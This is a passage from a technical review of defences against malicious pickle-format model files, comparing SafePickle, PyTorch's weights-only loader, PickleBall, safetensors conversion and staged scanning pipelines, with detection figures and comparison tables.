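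- F1 for malicious files: 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 4 + 2) = 82.4%
- F1 for harmless files: 2 × 126 / (2 × 126 + 2 + 4) = 97.7%
- Average of the two: 90.0%

The scanners' published scores match the first kind of calculation, so the fair comparison is probably between 82.4% and 62.8%, which still favors SafePickle but by a smaller margin.

The same random forest had a published F1 of 81.2% on the PickleBall collection, which it had not seen in training. It detected 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. If the test used all 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, those rates give an F1 of about 59% for malicious files. Picklescan, an existing import scanner, scored 86.8% on this collection, so SafePickle did worse on these unfamiliar files by either figure.

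SafePickle did better on unusual packaging, catching all nine wrapped test files. It also caught all five files from real uploads. Its reported time is under a millisecond per file, and 0.016 milliseconds for the fastest version. That is hardly long enough to open a file, so the figure probably covers running the classifier but not reading the opcodes.

Ohayon and colleagues have not tested SafePickle against attackers who know how it works and adjust the opcode frequencies in their files. They leave this to future work, so the scores apply only to attackers who were not trying to evade the scanner.

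### PyTorch's weights-only loader

Restricted loaders run on the user's computer and do not depend on a hub's scan results. They also read exactly the pickle they load, so they avoid the mismatch between scanner and loader that hid the two models ReversingLabs found.

PyTorch has used such a loader by default since version 2.6. According to PyTorch, it allows only the functions and classes needed for a state dict of ordinary tensors, plus some basic types. It also cannot import new modules while loading, so a pickle cannot do harm through an import alone. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error message that names the function and explains how to add it to the allowlist or turn off the restriction, with a warning to do either only for a trusted source. PyTorch can also list all the functions in a file that are not yet allowed.

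Kellas and colleagues measured how often the loader refuses real models. They were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that the loader does not allow. Users had downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the previous month. The 15.4% is a share of popular pickle-only repositories, although Ohayon and colleagues quote it as 15% of the files on Hugging Face.

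On the PickleBall collection, the loader blocked all 84 malicious files and refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Picklescan flagged about as many harmless files when unknown imports counted as detections, probably because both lists leave out the same libraries. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load. Flair does this, which leaves its users relying on scanners. An administrator can force the restriction on for every call to PyTorch's loading function, but flair's models would then fail to load.

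PyTorch warns that its restricted loader does not prevent a file from exhausting the computer's resources, and that a malicious file might still corrupt memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in the loader that let a file run commands in versions up to 2.5.1, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The restriction was optional in those versions, so the flaw affected people who had deliberately chosen the safer setting. Version 2.6 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which a crafted file could corrupt memory.

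Even a permitted function without flaws might do harm when combined with others in an unexpected way. Qin and colleagues know of such attacks on other allowlists but not on PyTorch's. Debian's copy of PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox.

### A separate policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues' loader, PickleBall, replaces PyTorch's single list with one for each library. It derives each list from the library's source code, assuming that a harmless pickle needs only the functions that rebuild the library's own model class. The resulting policy specifies the functions and classes that a pickle may import and the smaller set that it may call.

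For example, in the toy library that stores its tensors' numbers in a separate file, the `Model` class has one attribute, a tensor named `weights`.

1. PickleBall starts with `Model`. The class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall allows pickles to import it and puts the types of its attributes in a queue.
2. The queue now holds `Tensor`. This class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for reading weights, so PickleBall allows pickles to import and call that function.
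3. The function's only argument is a file name, which is plain text. The queue is empty, and the policy is complete.

A pickle loaded under this policy can build a `Model` and read weights, but it cannot call a function that runs commands.

Real policies are much looser. For the 16 libraries in the study, they allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports, although the models of any one library used at most 63. They let a pickle call only 61 to 64 functions, and this list of callable functions limits an attacker more than the list of imports does.

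Python code can also add attributes that do not appear in a class definition, so a policy can leave out something that a harmless model needs. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with an empty stand-in object and raises an error only if something later uses that object. Twelve flair models loaded successfully despite such gaps because the missing objects held only records of the models' training.

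PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files under every policy and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, or 79.8%.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall helps with models from four libraries and does slightly worse on those from a fifth. Of its 51 failures, 44 involved YOLO models that refer to the same class by different names, which looks fixable.

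Ohayon and colleagues make several criticisms of PickleBall. One is that it trusts the library's source code, so if an attacker has altered the library, the policy will permit the attacker's functions. This is true but matters little, because users have to install and run the library to use the model, and an attacker who controls it does not need a malicious pickle. A stronger criticism is that someone has to make a new policy whenever a library changes, with tools that are not trivial to set up. Making a policy took at most 30 seconds, but Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing up to about 100 lines in each.

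Ohayon and colleagues also object that an attacker could build an exploit from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues say the same of their own system but know of no such attack. It is still unknown whether one is possible against either restricted loader.

### Conversion to safetensors

The most thorough solution is to remove the program from the file. Hugging Face runs a tool that copies a PyTorch model's weights to a safetensors file and offers it to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can request this conversion for any public repository.

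In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed the tool's pull requests across 35,094 repositories up to August 2024. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face staff accepted 93% of the pull requests they received.

Conversion also leaves the old file in place. Casey and colleagues sampled older repositories that were still active and found that 98.7% of those that had converted a model kept the PyTorch version. A program that prefers the old format will still load the pickle.

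In the few pull requests with a real discussion, some owners reported converted files that would not load or gave worse results, and several wanted to check the output before accepting. The format also leaves out the model's structure, so a user may still have to run the uploader's code files.

The converter has to read the pickle, which has left it open to attack. In February 2024 HiddenLayer reported that a malicious model could hijack Hugging Face's conversion service, because the service loaded the file with PyTorch's ordinary loading function. Casey and colleagues think Hugging Face released a corrected version the next month. Anyone who converts untrusted models should use a restricted loader or a sandbox.

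Once a model file has been converted to safetensors, the risk from it is very low. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports an outside security audit and adds that nobody can prove a program has no flaws. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced the format's transfer in April, so it no longer belongs to a single company.

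### How the methods compare

The false-alarm column includes harmless files that a loader refuses to open. The figures come from different collections, so only large differences mean anything.

| Method | What it inspects | Cost | False alarms | Dependence on known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte signatures (ClamAV) | Bytes of the file and of anything it can unpack | 11.9 s per file, much less with the database already loaded | 0.15% to 0.85% | High: someone has to write a pattern first |
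| Byte n-gram classifier | Bytes of the file | Milliseconds, for Windows programs | Not measured on model files | Fairly high: it learns from known malware but can catch variants |
| Denylist of imports (ModelScan, picklescan) | Names of imports | 0.2 to 3.4 s per file | 5% to 8% in most tests | Medium: the function must be on the list, but the script does not matter |
| Fickling's machine-learning allowlist | Names of imports | Under 0.3 s per file for the default check | 1% in its developers' test | Low |
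| SafePickle | Frequencies of opcodes | Under 1 ms, probably without reading the file | 3% on its own data, 39% on other data | Fairly high: it learns from known attacks |
| DITTO | How the pickle uses risky imports | 4.2 s per file | 0.7% | Low |
| Weights-only loader | Imports, during loading | Very little | 38% of the PickleBall files | Low |
| PickleBall | Imports and calls, during loading | About 14 s per library, then 0.4 ms per load | 20% | Low |
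| Conversion to safetensors | Nothing: it removes the program | One conversion per model | None, but some models cannot be converted fully | None, for code in the weights file |

### Where a fast byte filter fits

Raff and colleagues put their byte n-gram classifier in front of slower tools to save time. A first filter like this would save little time on pickles, because reading the opcodes takes only a fraction of a second. At its measured detection rates, ClamAV used as the first filter would also keep at least 73 of every 100 malicious pickles from reaching the later checks.

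An import allowlist is a better first stage. In the earlier example of a million pickles, 100 of them malicious, the allowlist would flag all 100 and about 10,000 harmless files if Fickling's published rates hold. DITTO could examine the flagged files in 12 hours on one machine, compared with 49 days for the whole million. If DITTO's false-alarm rate stayed at 0.7%, a person would have about 70 harmless files to check along with the malicious ones. The real number would probably be higher, because the files that an allowlist flags are harder to judge than most.

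The byte filter belongs alongside this chain, where it can add alarms but cannot clear a file. At ClamAV's lower rate, it would add about 1,500 false alarms per million files, a modest increase in the second stage's work. It covers scripts, as well as pickles that the other tools cannot parse. When Cisco uploaded two of its odd pickles to Hugging Face, ClamAV marked both as suspicious, while the status of other scanners there stayed at "Queued".

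An import scanner reports that a pickle imports `exec`, and a matching signature's name may also identify the attack tool in the script. If only the byte filter raises an alarm and the pickle's imports are all on the allowlist, the match is probably either a coincidence or a payload elsewhere in the file, so the reviewer should look at the bytes outside the pickle first.
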